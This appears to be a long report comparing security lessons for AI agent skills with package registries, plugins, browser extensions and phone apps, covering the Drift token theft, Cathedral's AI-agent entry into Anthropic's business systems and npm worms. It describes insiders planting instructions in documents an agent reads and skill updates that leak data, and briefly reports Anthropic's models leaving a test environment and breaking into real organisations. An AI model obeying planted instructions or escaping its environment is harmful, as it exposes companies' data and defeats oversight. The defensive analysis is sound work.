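In August 2025, attackers copied data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used Salesloft's Drift chatbot. They did not need to talk to the chatbot because they had stolen the tokens that gave it access to those accounts. Salesloft confirmed that they had been in its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025). The attackers had also taken tokens for Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI (Krebs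 on Security, 2025).

One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline of the attack. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. On 12 August, an intruder logged in to its Salesforce account with the stolen credential and began studying how the support system worked. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Cloudflare learned of the problem from its vendors on 23 August.

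The damage could have spread further because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. The attackers had been looking for such credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud, which could have let them into the systems of their victims' customers.

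Drift's customers had overlooked Salesloft's store of tokens as a channel for attack. They had also given a chatbot for website visitors a credential that, in Cloudflare's case, could read all the support correspondence the company kept in Salesforce, going back years. The theft would have worked just as well if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same access, so it is evidence about credentials rather than language models.

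Cloudflare disconnected all outside services from Salesforce, gave them new credentials and began replacing those credentials every week. If it had already been replacing them weekly, a token stolen in June would have stopped working long before August. This would not have helped if the attackers had stayed inside Salesloft and could steal each new token.

### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

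In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in business software made by other companies. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding weaknesses.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a draft report that Cathedral showed to the Washington Post. According to the draft, the agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Cathedral called the result a warning to every American company about ordinary business software.

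Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, time that the 12-hour figure leaves out.

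Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, according to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

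Both sides have reasons to present the episode as they do. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's business depends on customers trusting it with their data. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but he called connected third-party applications a huge problem for everyone.

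In this case the attackers used their own agents to speed up the search and did not hijack any of Anthropic's. But much as in the Drift theft, the uncounted channel was a supplier's product with a connection into company records. Anthropic's own software had withstood several days of attempts, so testing only that software would have given a misleadingly good result.

A breach at a supplier's own supplier can also expose a system. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and traces that access to an earlier breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI companies. The Mercor breach in turn followed one at LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to AI models. A threat model that covered only Anthropic's direct suppliers would have included Mercor but not LiteLLM.

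### Broad permissions and insiders

Large organisations connect their systems so that one login works for many of them. The security specialist Joshua Wright calls the result "authorization sprawl", in which an intruder with one valid token can move between systems without breaking into any of them.

An agent can make this worse by using broad permissions that employees have but rarely exercise. Suppose everyone in a company can technically open an old folder of acquisition plans, but nobody remembers it exists. An agent that searches all the files its user may open can find the folder in seconds. An attacker whose text steers the agent, or an employee who asks it the right question, can then find the folder just as quickly.

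Closed systems trust insiders more than outsiders. An insider who wants to misuse an agent can try different wordings on the company's real agent, whereas an outsider has to guess which tools it has. The insider can also write the documents the agent relies on. For example, an employee of the insurer from earlier sections could add a line to the claims manual telling the agent to approve invoices from a particular repair shop. A filter that checks only outside content would not check that line.

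If the agent acts through a shared account, its log may show that it approved the invoices but not who changed the manual. The company would also need the manual's edit history. Limiting who can edit the sources an agent reads is as important here as limiting who can message it.

Insider threats don't always involve software. Yildirim reports that a former OpenAI engineer has been accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. The accusation is unproven and doesn't involve an AI agent, but a company with valuable secrets has to consider what someone with legitimate access could do.

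### One flaw for every customer

People who run their own OpenClaw agents choose different models, skills and settings, so an attack on one agent may fail on another. In a closed system, every employee usually has the same agent, so an attacker who finds one email that works can send it to the entire staff. Administrators can also push an approved skill to everyone at once, and a malicious update to that skill would spread the same way.

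A closed product is uniform across the vendor's customers as well as within each company. ServiceNow's shared key worked for any customer with the affected software, and its powerful agent and administrator role had the same IDs everywhere. An attacker could have written the attack once and reused it by changing only the web address and the victim's email. A rare flaw in a closed product can therefore cause losses across a whole company, or hundreds of companies, at once.

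Central control also makes repairs faster. The table shows how four of the cases ended.

| Case | When the vendor acted | What customers still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs reported it in January 2025; Microsoft finished the patch in May | Nothing |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September 2025 | Check trusted addresses and existing leads |
| ServiceNow | AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025; ServiceNow updated most hosted systems by 30 October | Install the update, if they hosted the software themselves |
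| Drift | Data theft began by 8 August 2025; Salesloft revoked the Salesforce connections on 20 August | Replace all connected credentials and look for others in the stolen data |

ServiceNow protected most of its hosted customers within a week, before they had read about the flaw. OpenClaw has no way to do this for people who run their own copies, and many were still using vulnerable versions after a fix was available.

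The disadvantage is that customers can't shorten the wait. Copilot remained vulnerable for months after Aim Labs' report, and customers who didn't know about the flaw had no reason to change anything. In the Drift case, Salesloft's first public notice asked customers to reconnect the chatbot to Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens. A company relying on it could have underestimated the problem for almost a week, until Google's warning on 26 August.

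A customer can still prepare to disconnect a product without the vendor's help. Anthropic disabled the business software that Cathedral had used and turned it back on only after the suppliers confirmed their fixes. This works if the customer knows in advance which accounts and tokens each product uses and can manage without the product for a few days.

### Agents that employees install themselves

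Even if a company's approved agent is closed, an employee may also run an open one. For example, a salesperson might install OpenClaw on a personal computer to keep up with email and give it access to the work mailbox. Skills written by strangers can then influence a program that reads the company's mail without the IT department's approval.

The company's controls on its official agent don't apply to an agent that an employee runs on a home computer and connects to a work account. The company's list of permitted skills covers only the official product, and its network filters may not cover the home computer. If the employee leaves, closing the work account should end the agent's access, but any mail the agent copied into its memory stays on the personal machine.

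Criminals have already exploited the approval step. Krebs on Security describes a 2025 campaign in which callers persuaded employees to connect a malicious application to their organisation's Salesforce account. The campaign led to data theft and extortion at companies including Adidas, Allianz Life and Qantas, and Google disclosed that the attackers had reached one of its Salesforce accounts. No AI agent was involved, but an unapproved agent gets access the same way, by asking an employee who is allowed to grant it.

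Requiring an administrator to approve every new application closes this route for services that support such a rule. The rule won't stop an employee from pasting documents into an agent or letting an agent control a browser that is already signed in. Employees have a reason to work around the rule if the approved agent can't do what they need. A company that offers a supervised way to try new agents may learn about more of the agents its employees use than a company that only forbids them.

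Estimates of how common unapproved agents are can be unreliable, because employees may not admit to using a forbidden tool and inventories of company laptops miss personal machines. AIR's count of agents reached by its test skill included some on corporate accounts, which proves that such agents exist but doesn't show what share of companies have them. AIR also has a commercial interest in the issue, since it sells products for controlling these agents.

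### What the incident records leave out

We can't tell from the published cases whether closed systems are safer than open ones, because there is no reliable count of deployments for either. For example, open agents could have 30 known incidents and closed ones 10, but the incident rates would be equal if three times as many open agents were deployed.

Of these incidents, only the Drift theft was a confirmed crime. Security companies discovered EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the ServiceNow flaw, which have no known victims. Cathedral's entry was a test under a bounty programme, though the two sides dispute whether it followed the rules. Databases can make discovered vulnerabilities look like attacks. The title of the OECD entry on Copilot Studio and Agentforce refers to attacks that led to data leaks, but its summary describes vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered and the vendors patched.

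Many flaws also never become public. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents but did not publicise the flaws. It adds that there is no established framework for disclosing agent vulnerabilities. A vendor that hosts its own product can fix it without asking customers to install anything, so it has less need to publish a notice. OpenClaw's code and many of its security reports are public, which makes its record look worse by comparison.

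Victims may not know they were attacked. The Record reports three incidents in which Anthropic's models left a test environment and broke into real organisations, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test machines connected to the internet. The organisations had not detected the activity. Anthropic found it by reviewing its own records, and had yet to contact one of them when it published its account.

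## Lessons from package registries and website plugins

Agents are too new to have a long incident record, but package registries and website plugins have had similar problems for years. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and PyPI, its Python counterpart, almost anyone can publish code that other people install with one command. WordPress site owners add plugins in much the same way. The installed code usually runs with broad permissions, as a skill's scripts do on an agent's machine.

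### How dependencies concentrate trust

Most packages use other packages. If package A uses B and B uses C, a developer who installs A also gets C, perhaps without having heard of its author. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) mapped these links across 676,539 npm packages, using data up to April 2018. For each package, they counted the other packages its users had to trust (for A, these are B and C). They also measured its reach, meaning the packages that depend on it directly or indirectly (for C, these are A and B).

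The average package used only 2.8 others directly, but installing it meant trusting about 80 packages and 40 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. Each of these packages ran with the full privileges of the program that loaded it. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected more than 134,000 others.

To estimate how much damage several stolen accounts could do, the researchers started with the maintainer who had the greatest reach and kept adding whoever brought in the most new packages. Twenty maintainers were enough to reach more than half of npm. This method doesn't always find the smallest possible group, so fewer might have been enough.

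A registry can also use this concentration to decide where to start. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts. Vetting code would take more work, because someone has to read every new release. For the 400 most popular packages, one new release of each came to more than 100,000 changed lines in total.

Nobody can draw the same map for skills, because the format doesn't require a list of dependencies. But a skill can include instructions to install an npm package or another skill, so its users may be trusting people they don't know about. A reviewer should treat everything the agent would install by following those instructions as part of the skill. A skill registry can also copy the idea of protecting its most widely used publishers first.

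### When a trusted component changes hands

In 2018, the author of event-stream, a popular npm package, gave it to a volunteer called right9ctrl, who had made several useful contributions. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, right9ctrl released a version on 4 September that depended on a new package, flatmap-stream, created for the attack. The flatmap-stream files on GitHub looked harmless, but the copy on npm contained disguised code for stealing bitcoins.

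According to Snyk, the attack went unnoticed for two and a half months, until a user, Ayrton Sparling, reported the strange dependency on 20 November. npm's security team heard about the problem on 26 November, removed the malicious code and took over the package, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 1,165 other packages with at least as much reach, so an attacker could have chosen many other targets.

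*WordPress Plugins Get a Bad Rap. This Is Why* (2026) describes a similar case with WordPress plugins. A company had spent eight years building more than 30 of them, with hundreds of thousands of active installations. A buyer paid a six-figure sum for the plugins on Flippa, a public marketplace for online businesses. The buyer's first change to the code was a backdoor disguised as a routine compatibility update.

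This risk carries over to skills almost unchanged. Stronger logins don't help, because the new owner has a legitimate account. A good track record doesn't help either, since the previous owner earned it and it may be what the buyer is paying for. A skill registry could announce each change of owner and hold the next release for review. Otherwise, an operator might see only an ordinary update from a familiar name.

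### Packages that spread themselves

Shai-Hulud, a worm (a self-spreading program) that appeared in September 2025, stole access tokens from infected machines and used them to publish infected versions of more packages. In *Rok po Shai-Hulud*, Heglas (2026) puts the number of compromised packages at more than 500. An attacker no longer had to win over each maintainer, because one careless installation could expose every package the victim could publish.

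The largest npm compromise of 2026 in reported reach was ChainDrop, a variant of the same worm. On 4 August, attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that the worm compromised more than 430 packages. Microsoft describes how it spread:

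1. A developer installs an infected package, and npm runs a script before the installation finishes.
2. The script searches the machine for keys to npm, GitHub and cloud services.
3. If it finds an npm token, it lists every package that the token can publish.
4. It downloads the latest version of each package, adds the worm, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result.
5. If it finds a GitHub token, it can add files to the victim's code repositories that start the worm again when someone uses Claude or the code editor Visual Studio Code.

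The two billion monthly installs measure the packages' normal popularity, not how many people installed an infected version. Heglas cites a count of roughly 1,300 public GitHub repositories that the worm created to hold stolen data. This is closer to a count of victims, but it would miss thefts in which the worm used its primary method, sending the data straight to the attackers' server.

Hijacked packages like these cause most of the exposure on npm. Researchers at the software company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, only 7% were hijacked legitimate packages, but those accounted for more than 99% of the recorded downloads.

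Skills could also spread a worm if a skill's script found the token its victim uses to publish other skills. The Databricks result also suggests that one harmful update to a widely used skill could matter more than hundreds of fake skills, so counting malicious uploads, as researchers did after ClawHavoc, may draw attention away from the larger risk.

### Protecting publishers' accounts

Two-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a six-digit code from a phone. An attack on PyPI users in July 2025 showed that the form of two-factor login matters, although PyPI (2025) wrote that any form generally prevents phishing. Emails sent users to pypj.org, which displayed the real PyPI site and passed on whatever they typed. EuroPython's *Anatomy of a Phishing Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers relayed the six-digit codes in real time. They took over four accounts and uploaded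 malicious versions of num2words, a popular package.

The relay did not work against WebAuthn, a login standard for security keys and passkeys. The browser ties each WebAuthn login to the site's address, so pypi.org rejects a response created for pypj.org. PyPI has since added an email check for people who log in with codes. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of its active users had a login method that resists phishing, according to PyPI (2025).

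Even the strongest login doesn't stop a worm that steals tokens, because the worm uses those tokens instead of logging in. ChainDrop checked whether each stolen npm token could bypass the two-factor requirement. npm had abolished its oldest type of token in February 2026 and restricted the others further in August.

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. The publisher tells the registry which code repository and automated build process may release the package. Each time that process runs, it receives a token that expires soon afterwards. PyPI introduced the system in 2023 and npm in July 2025. Some of the repositories that Shai-Hulud compromised exposed long-lived PyPI tokens, the kind that trusted publishing replaces. PyPI revoked them and found no evidence of misuse.

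The arrangement depends on the repository keeping the same owner. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers claim abandoned repository names that npm still trusted. GitHub, which owns npm, now cancels such links if nobody validates them within 48 hours. The skills whose repositories AIR found open to takeover had a similar weakness.

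In June 2026, GitHub also began making the most influential npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. This could help against attacks like the one in March on Axios, a widely used package for web requests. According to Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* (2026), the attacker changed the email address on the maintainer's account to lock him out and then published two malicious versions. Under the new rule, changing the address would have blocked publishing for three days. The attacker could have left the address alone, but then the maintainer would have kept access to the account.

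All these protections would work for a skill registry, because they apply to the publisher's account, not the content published from it. ClawHub already requires publishers to have a GitHub account, so more secure GitHub logins help protect ClawHub too.

### What a provenance record proves

A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository and build process produced a package. It can expose an impostor, because someone who uploads a lookalike can't produce a record from the original's repository. But it doesn't show that the code is safe, as an attack in May on TanStack, a family of tools for building websites, demonstrated. SLSA (2026), the project behind a common standard for these records, explains the attack in three stages:

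1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated check ran the attacker's code inside the trusted repository.
2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release process also used.
3. When the release process loaded the planted files, they read its short-lived publishing token from memory and sent malicious packages to npm.

An attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). All of them had valid provenance records naming the right repository and build process. SLSA points out that a build service that met its stricter level, which keeps builds from affecting one another, would have blocked the attack. It also notes that both build runs had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs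 could have revealed the problem within minutes.

Isolation would not have protected keyv, because the attackers put the malicious files into the source repository and the normal release process packaged them unchanged. OSV's entry on the malicious release, *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), notes that provenance "attests build integrity, not source integrity".

Provenance checks could have protected some users in the Axios case. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) notes that the previous legitimate version had come through GitHub's build service. Software that accepted only releases from that service would have rejected a version uploaded directly from the maintainer's account. The blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that provenance would not have helped because a release from the maintainer's hijacked session would have carried the right name,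 but a check on the release's build service does not rely on that name.

With staged publishing, the build service can only propose a release, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second factor before anyone can install it. npm introduced this as an option in May and made it the default for new trusted-publishing set-ups on 3 September, a month after ChainDrop.

Provenance is as useful against lookalike skills, such as the copies Zenity found on skills.sh, as it is against lookalike packages. Like pinning a version, it doesn't cover web pages that the skill links to.

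### Waiting before installing

Many attackers rely on people installing a new version before anyone has examined it. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's dependency updater, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, unless it fixes a security flaw. npm has a similar optional setting. The table shows what effect a three-day wait would have had on four attacks. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes the last one, MALFEX, a campaign of eight malicious packages.

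| Attack | How long it lasted | Would three days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Two and a half months until a user reported it | No |
| Axios, March 2026 | About three hours until npm removed the versions | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Hours until npm removed the versions | Yes |
| MALFEX, from August 2023 | Up to three years until the October 2026 report | No |

A three-day wait works well against hijacked popular packages, which many people are watching, but badly against quiet attacks on obscure ones. It also needs somebody to check new versions during the wait. npm scans every new version, but scanning alone isn't enough. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September npm's scanner missed a version of the worm that researchers had already documented.

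npm 12, the latest major version of the installation program, no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user approves them. This would have stopped the script that started ChainDrop. Turning off scripts had not been a complete defence in earlier versions, because a dependency fetched directly from a code repository could still run an attacker's program during installation. npm 12 therefore blocks those dependencies by default as well.

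GitHub introduced so many changes within a few months that it is hard to measure how much each has helped. ChainDrop still compromised hundreds of packages after most were available, though many of these changes were optional or required users to update.

An operator can easily apply a waiting period to new versions of skills. Blocking installation scripts is less helpful, since a skill's instructions can include the same command for the agent to run.

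### Malicious plugins that stay on websites

The best evidence of how long malicious add-ons can stay installed comes from WordPress. For *Mistrust Plugins You Must*, Kasturi, Fuller and colleagues (2022) built YODA, a program that looks for malicious plugins and traces where they came from. They ran it on backups of more than 400,000 websites, going back to 2012. Because the backups recorded each site over time, YODA could show whether a plugin was malicious when the owner installed it or became so later.

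YODA found 47,337 malicious plugins on 24,931 websites, about 6% of those it examined, according to CPO Magazine. It examined backups from CodeGuard, a commercial service, so the share may differ for websites whose owners don't pay for backups.

Some of the malicious plugins were already infected when sellers offered them on legitimate marketplaces. Others were pirated copies of paid plugins, given away with malware added. Attackers also infected plugins that had been harmless when the owners installed them. Buyers had paid a total of $834,000 for the plugins in this last group. Checking them carefully before buying would not have prevented the infections.

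More than 94% of the malicious plugins were still active when the Georgia Tech researchers finished. The university advised website owners to delete such plugins completely and reinstall clean versions, and it published YODA's code so that others could search for malicious plugins (Georgia Tech, 2022).

Fast removal from a registry matters for skills too, because it protects everyone who has not yet installed the harmful version. A skill registry might remove such a version faster than npm did for TanStack. According to devtake, npm's rules kept TanStack from withdrawing the malicious versions at once because other packages depended on them. Skills without formal dependencies would rarely cause this problem. But the WordPress record suggests that most owners won't clean up by themselves, so a skill registry should be able to warn every agent that has a malicious skill installed, or disable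 the skill remotely.

Removal doesn't undo a theft either. The TanStack attack reached the software company Grafana Labs on its first day, but outside investigators didn't start examining the resulting ransom incident until 1 June, three weeks later.

### Comparing code with its source

Comparing a published package with its public source can reveal tampering. It would have exposed flatmap-stream, whose npm copy differed from the files on GitHub. It would also have caught many ChainDrop releases, which Microsoft found had no matching change in the source code. Automated systems can do this check by rebuilding the package from source on a separate machine and comparing the results. The method fails if the attacker also changes the source, as in the keyv attack.

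An exact comparison detects changes to a skill's files just as well. It is especially useful for finding a skill that malware has altered on the operator's machine, because the installed copy should match the published one.

An update is harder to review when it changes natural-language instructions rather than code. A reviewer can trace which files new code opens and where it sends them. But suppose an update to a bug-reporting skill adds the line "Include the full configuration in each report so that support can reproduce the fault." A helpful publisher might write this, and so might a thief who can read the reports. The line's effect depends on the agent's model, what the configuration contains and who receives the report, none of which appears in a comparison of the old and new versions.

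A comparison won't detect the harmful part if it is on another website, as in AIR's experiment. A company could save a copy of each linked page and compare that too, but an attacker can show the reviewer's computer one page and the agent another.

### The case for open publication

Openness also helps defend these registries. Outsiders were able to find many of the attacks because the code was public. Sparling, for example, didn't need permission to inspect event-stream. Security companies now examine new packages all day, partly to advertise their products, and this benefits everyone who uses the registry.

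The TanStack attack is a good example of outside scrutiny working. TanStack's own systems raised no alarm, and it learned of the attack from a third party. It then published a detailed account of what went wrong. In June, GitHub made its standard tool for fetching code refuse outsiders' code in the situations that attackers most often exploit, and it stopped less trusted processes from changing the shared cache. These changes protect other projects with the same weaknesses, including those whose maintainers never heard of the attack.

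Customers of a closed product, such as the companies that used Drift, usually can't investigate in this way.

Making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it, though. The MALFEX packages were on a public registry for up to three years and were downloaded 40,000 times. People also tend to scrutinize popular code more, so a skill with a few dozen users may get no scrutiny.

Skills have one advantage here, because even people who can't program can read plain instructions and notice an odd request. Public catalogues also help researchers, and Liu and colleagues could not have done their study of malicious skills without them.

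## Lessons from browser extensions, phone apps and voice assistants

Package registries accept code from almost anyone, but the companies behind browsers, phones and voice assistants added two controls. A gatekeeper reviews add-ons or checks who publishes them, and a permission system limits what an installed add-on can do.

### How Chrome contains a faulty extension

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as blocking advertisements. In 2010, Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read any file and start other programs. A hostile web page that exploited a bug in an extension gained the same privileges. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less access than they had.

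They proposed a new design, which Google adopted for Chrome. It splits an extension into parts with different powers:

1. The content script reads and changes web pages. It can do little else except send messages to the core.
2. The core can use browser features, such as bookmarks, but only those the developer listed in a file called the manifest. It has no direct contact with web pages.
3. An optional separate program has the user's full privileges. Only the core can communicate with it, and most extensions don't need one.

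The browser also keeps the content script apart from the page's own scripts. Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains that both can change the page and see each other's changes, but neither can access the other's internal objects.

If a hostile page takes over the content script of a dictionary extension, the attacker can alter only that page, which they already controlled. To get further, they must send the extension's core a message that exploits a second bug, and even then they gain only the permissions listed in the extension's manifest.

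*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) reviewed 100 Chrome extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Chrome's defences mostly stopped websites from attacking extensions directly. They were less effective against attackers who could tamper with the network connection, for example when an extension loaded a script without encryption.

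The design protects users from honest developers' mistakes but does much less against a malicious publisher, who writes all the parts and chooses which permissions to request.

### Google's review of extensions

Google relies on review to keep malicious publishers out of the Chrome Web Store. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, the system Google built for this. Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of those submitted. WebEval had a detection rate of 96.5%, and Google removed half the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

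Fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped immediate detection, but they infected more than 50 million Chrome users. As on npm, a small share of the malicious uploads (about 1% for Chrome) caused most of the reported damage. A skill registry should therefore report how many uploads it blocked and how many users installed each malicious skill before its removal.

Harmful extensions have continued to get into the Chrome Web Store. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) found that "security-noteworthy" extensions stay in the store for years and affect almost 350 million users. This category includes malware, extensions that break store policies and extensions with vulnerable code, so the total is not a count of people who were attacked.

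### Trusted extensions that turned malicious

On 24 December 2024, a phishing attack gave an intruder access to the Chrome Web Store account of Cyberhaven, a data security company. The intruder published a malicious version of the company's extension, which Cyberhaven detected late on 25 December and removed within an hour. An outside investigation, described in Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025), confirmed that the code was designed to contact the attacker's servers.

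The attackers who targeted Cyberhaven also targeted other extensions, at least 36 in total with about 2.6 million users, according to a UAE government notice published by the financial centre ADGM (2025). They emailed developers and used a deceptive OAuth request. A strong login doesn't prevent this attack, because the developer is already signed in when the request appears.

Chrome normally updates extensions automatically, so the malicious version could reach users who had done nothing. Some package tools now wait three days before installing a new release, and the same delay would have protected these users from this version.

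Waiting would not have helped against ShadyPanda, a group that kept some of its extensions harmless for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five extensions with 300,000 users, including one called Clean Master, that had worked normally since 2018. In mid-2024, an update made them download and run new code every hour. The extensions then recorded which websites people visited and sent out that data.

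Most of the 4.3 million affected users came from a second operation. The publisher of Clean Master put five more extensions in the Edge store in 2023, and they gained over 4 million installs, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). Tom's Guide's *Over 4 million users hit with spyware* gives a total of 20 Chrome and 125 Edge extensions for the whole campaign.

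The hourly downloads let the group change the extensions' behaviour without submitting anything for review. The code also behaved harmlessly if someone opened the browser's developer tools. Chrome's current extension format forbids code from outside the reviewed package, but Google still has to detect violations. A skill registry could likewise forbid instructions on outside pages, though many legitimate skills link to documentation.

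Permissions didn't help much either. If an update asks for much broader permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. But an extension that can already read every page doesn't need a new permission to start recording what it reads.

Similar cases continued in 2026. In July, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a trusted extension with 1.6 million installs, after researchers found that it sent the domains people visited to an outside server (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*). In August, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described a group of extensions that stole login details and emptied cryptocurrency wallets.

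### Review and isolation on phones

Android and iOS isolate apps in much the same way. Each app has its own storage, which other apps can't normally read, so a malicious game can't simply open a banking app's files. Apps also need permission to use the camera, contacts or location.

The two systems differ more in who can distribute apps. Apple reviews the apps in its App Store, and in most countries ordinary iPhone users can't install apps from anywhere else. In the EU, Apple has allowed other app marketplaces since 2024, but it still checks the apps they offer. Google reviews apps for its Play store, but Android users can also install apps from other stores or websites, which is called sideloading.

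Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) reports "over 90 times more malware" from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Because Android isolates both kinds of app the same way, this suggests review adds protection beyond isolation. But Google does not explain how it calculated the figure, and it profits when people use Play. Criminals whom Play rejects may also move to other sources, which would increase the difference without reducing the total amount of malware.

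Android also has a permission that weakens the isolation between apps. It allows accessibility services to read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities. Criminals persuade users to grant the same permission to malicious apps, which can then operate a banking app without opening its files. iOS doesn't give ordinary apps an equivalent power.

### Whether people read permission requests

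A permission system that asks users to decide depends on their attention. Felt, Ha and colleagues tested this in *Android Permissions* (2012), when Android still showed the full list of permissions before each installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 people use phones in a laboratory.

In the laboratory, 17% of participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% didn't know that permissions existed, according to slides by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers. That 17% is only about four people, but 17.5% of the survey respondents also said they looked. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

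Felt and colleagues found that a minority of users noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well. These users can warn others by writing bad reviews, so a permission list may be useful even if most users ignore it. This works less well for an obscure app that no careful user has tried.

Android later began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needs them, as iOS does. A request for the camera makes more sense when the user has just pressed a button to take a photo. An agent's approval requests also appear at the moment of use, but they can be harder to judge because the operator may have to read a long command and work out what it will do, perhaps dozens of times a day. The 2012 result is a reason to test how many operators read such requests before counting approval as a strong control, though it can't be used to predict the number.

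### Android developer verification

Google is adding an identity check for apps distributed outside Play. Since 30 September 2026, apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have needed a registered developer whose identity Google has verified. This applies to Google-certified devices with Android 7 or newer, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026).

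The worldwide rollout of Android developer verification starts in January 2027 with Google Play and six phone makers' stores, then extends to every other install source over several months. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, by Google's count, registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

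Users can still install an unregistered app through what Google calls the advanced flow. They enable it in the developer settings, confirm their identity on the phone, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay is meant to counter scams in which a caller pressures the victim into installing something immediately. People who install apps from a computer with ADB, a developer tool, don't have to wait.

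Opponents object mainly to the control this gives Google. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the plan, points out that Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services, so it could later restrict or remove the flow without updating the operating system. The campaign also says that Google has removed legal apps at the request of authoritarian governments. But the campaign's claim that Google will block all unregistered apps is too strong, since its own page lists the steps for installing them.

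The digital rights group EFF asks why Google needs a driver's licence to judge whether an app is safe. An identity check doesn't inspect an app's code, so it can't show that the app is harmless. Google gives a narrower reason for the check, which is to stop people it has banned from returning under new names.

Android Authority reports that F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, can't register the apps as its own or force their volunteer developers to register, and that it expects the rule to end the project in its present form. Google has since published a guide for registering apps in open-source catalogues, but users would still be unable to install apps the normal way if the developers refuse to identify themselves. The software company Nextcloud and more than 30 other organisations have signed an open letter against the programme.

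It is too early to know whether the rule reduces malware. A similar check on a skill registry would make it harder for someone like the owner of hightower6eu, the account with 314 malicious skills, to return after a ban. It would not have stopped the Cyberhaven attack, because the intruder used a legitimate developer's account. A registry could limit the burden on anonymous volunteers by requiring identification only from publishers whose skills reach many users, much as Google exempts small hobby projects.

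### Alexa's certification test

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, also has add-ons called skills, but they work differently from agent skills. An Alexa skill usually runs on its developer's server and communicates with the user through Alexa. Amazon certifies each skill before publication.

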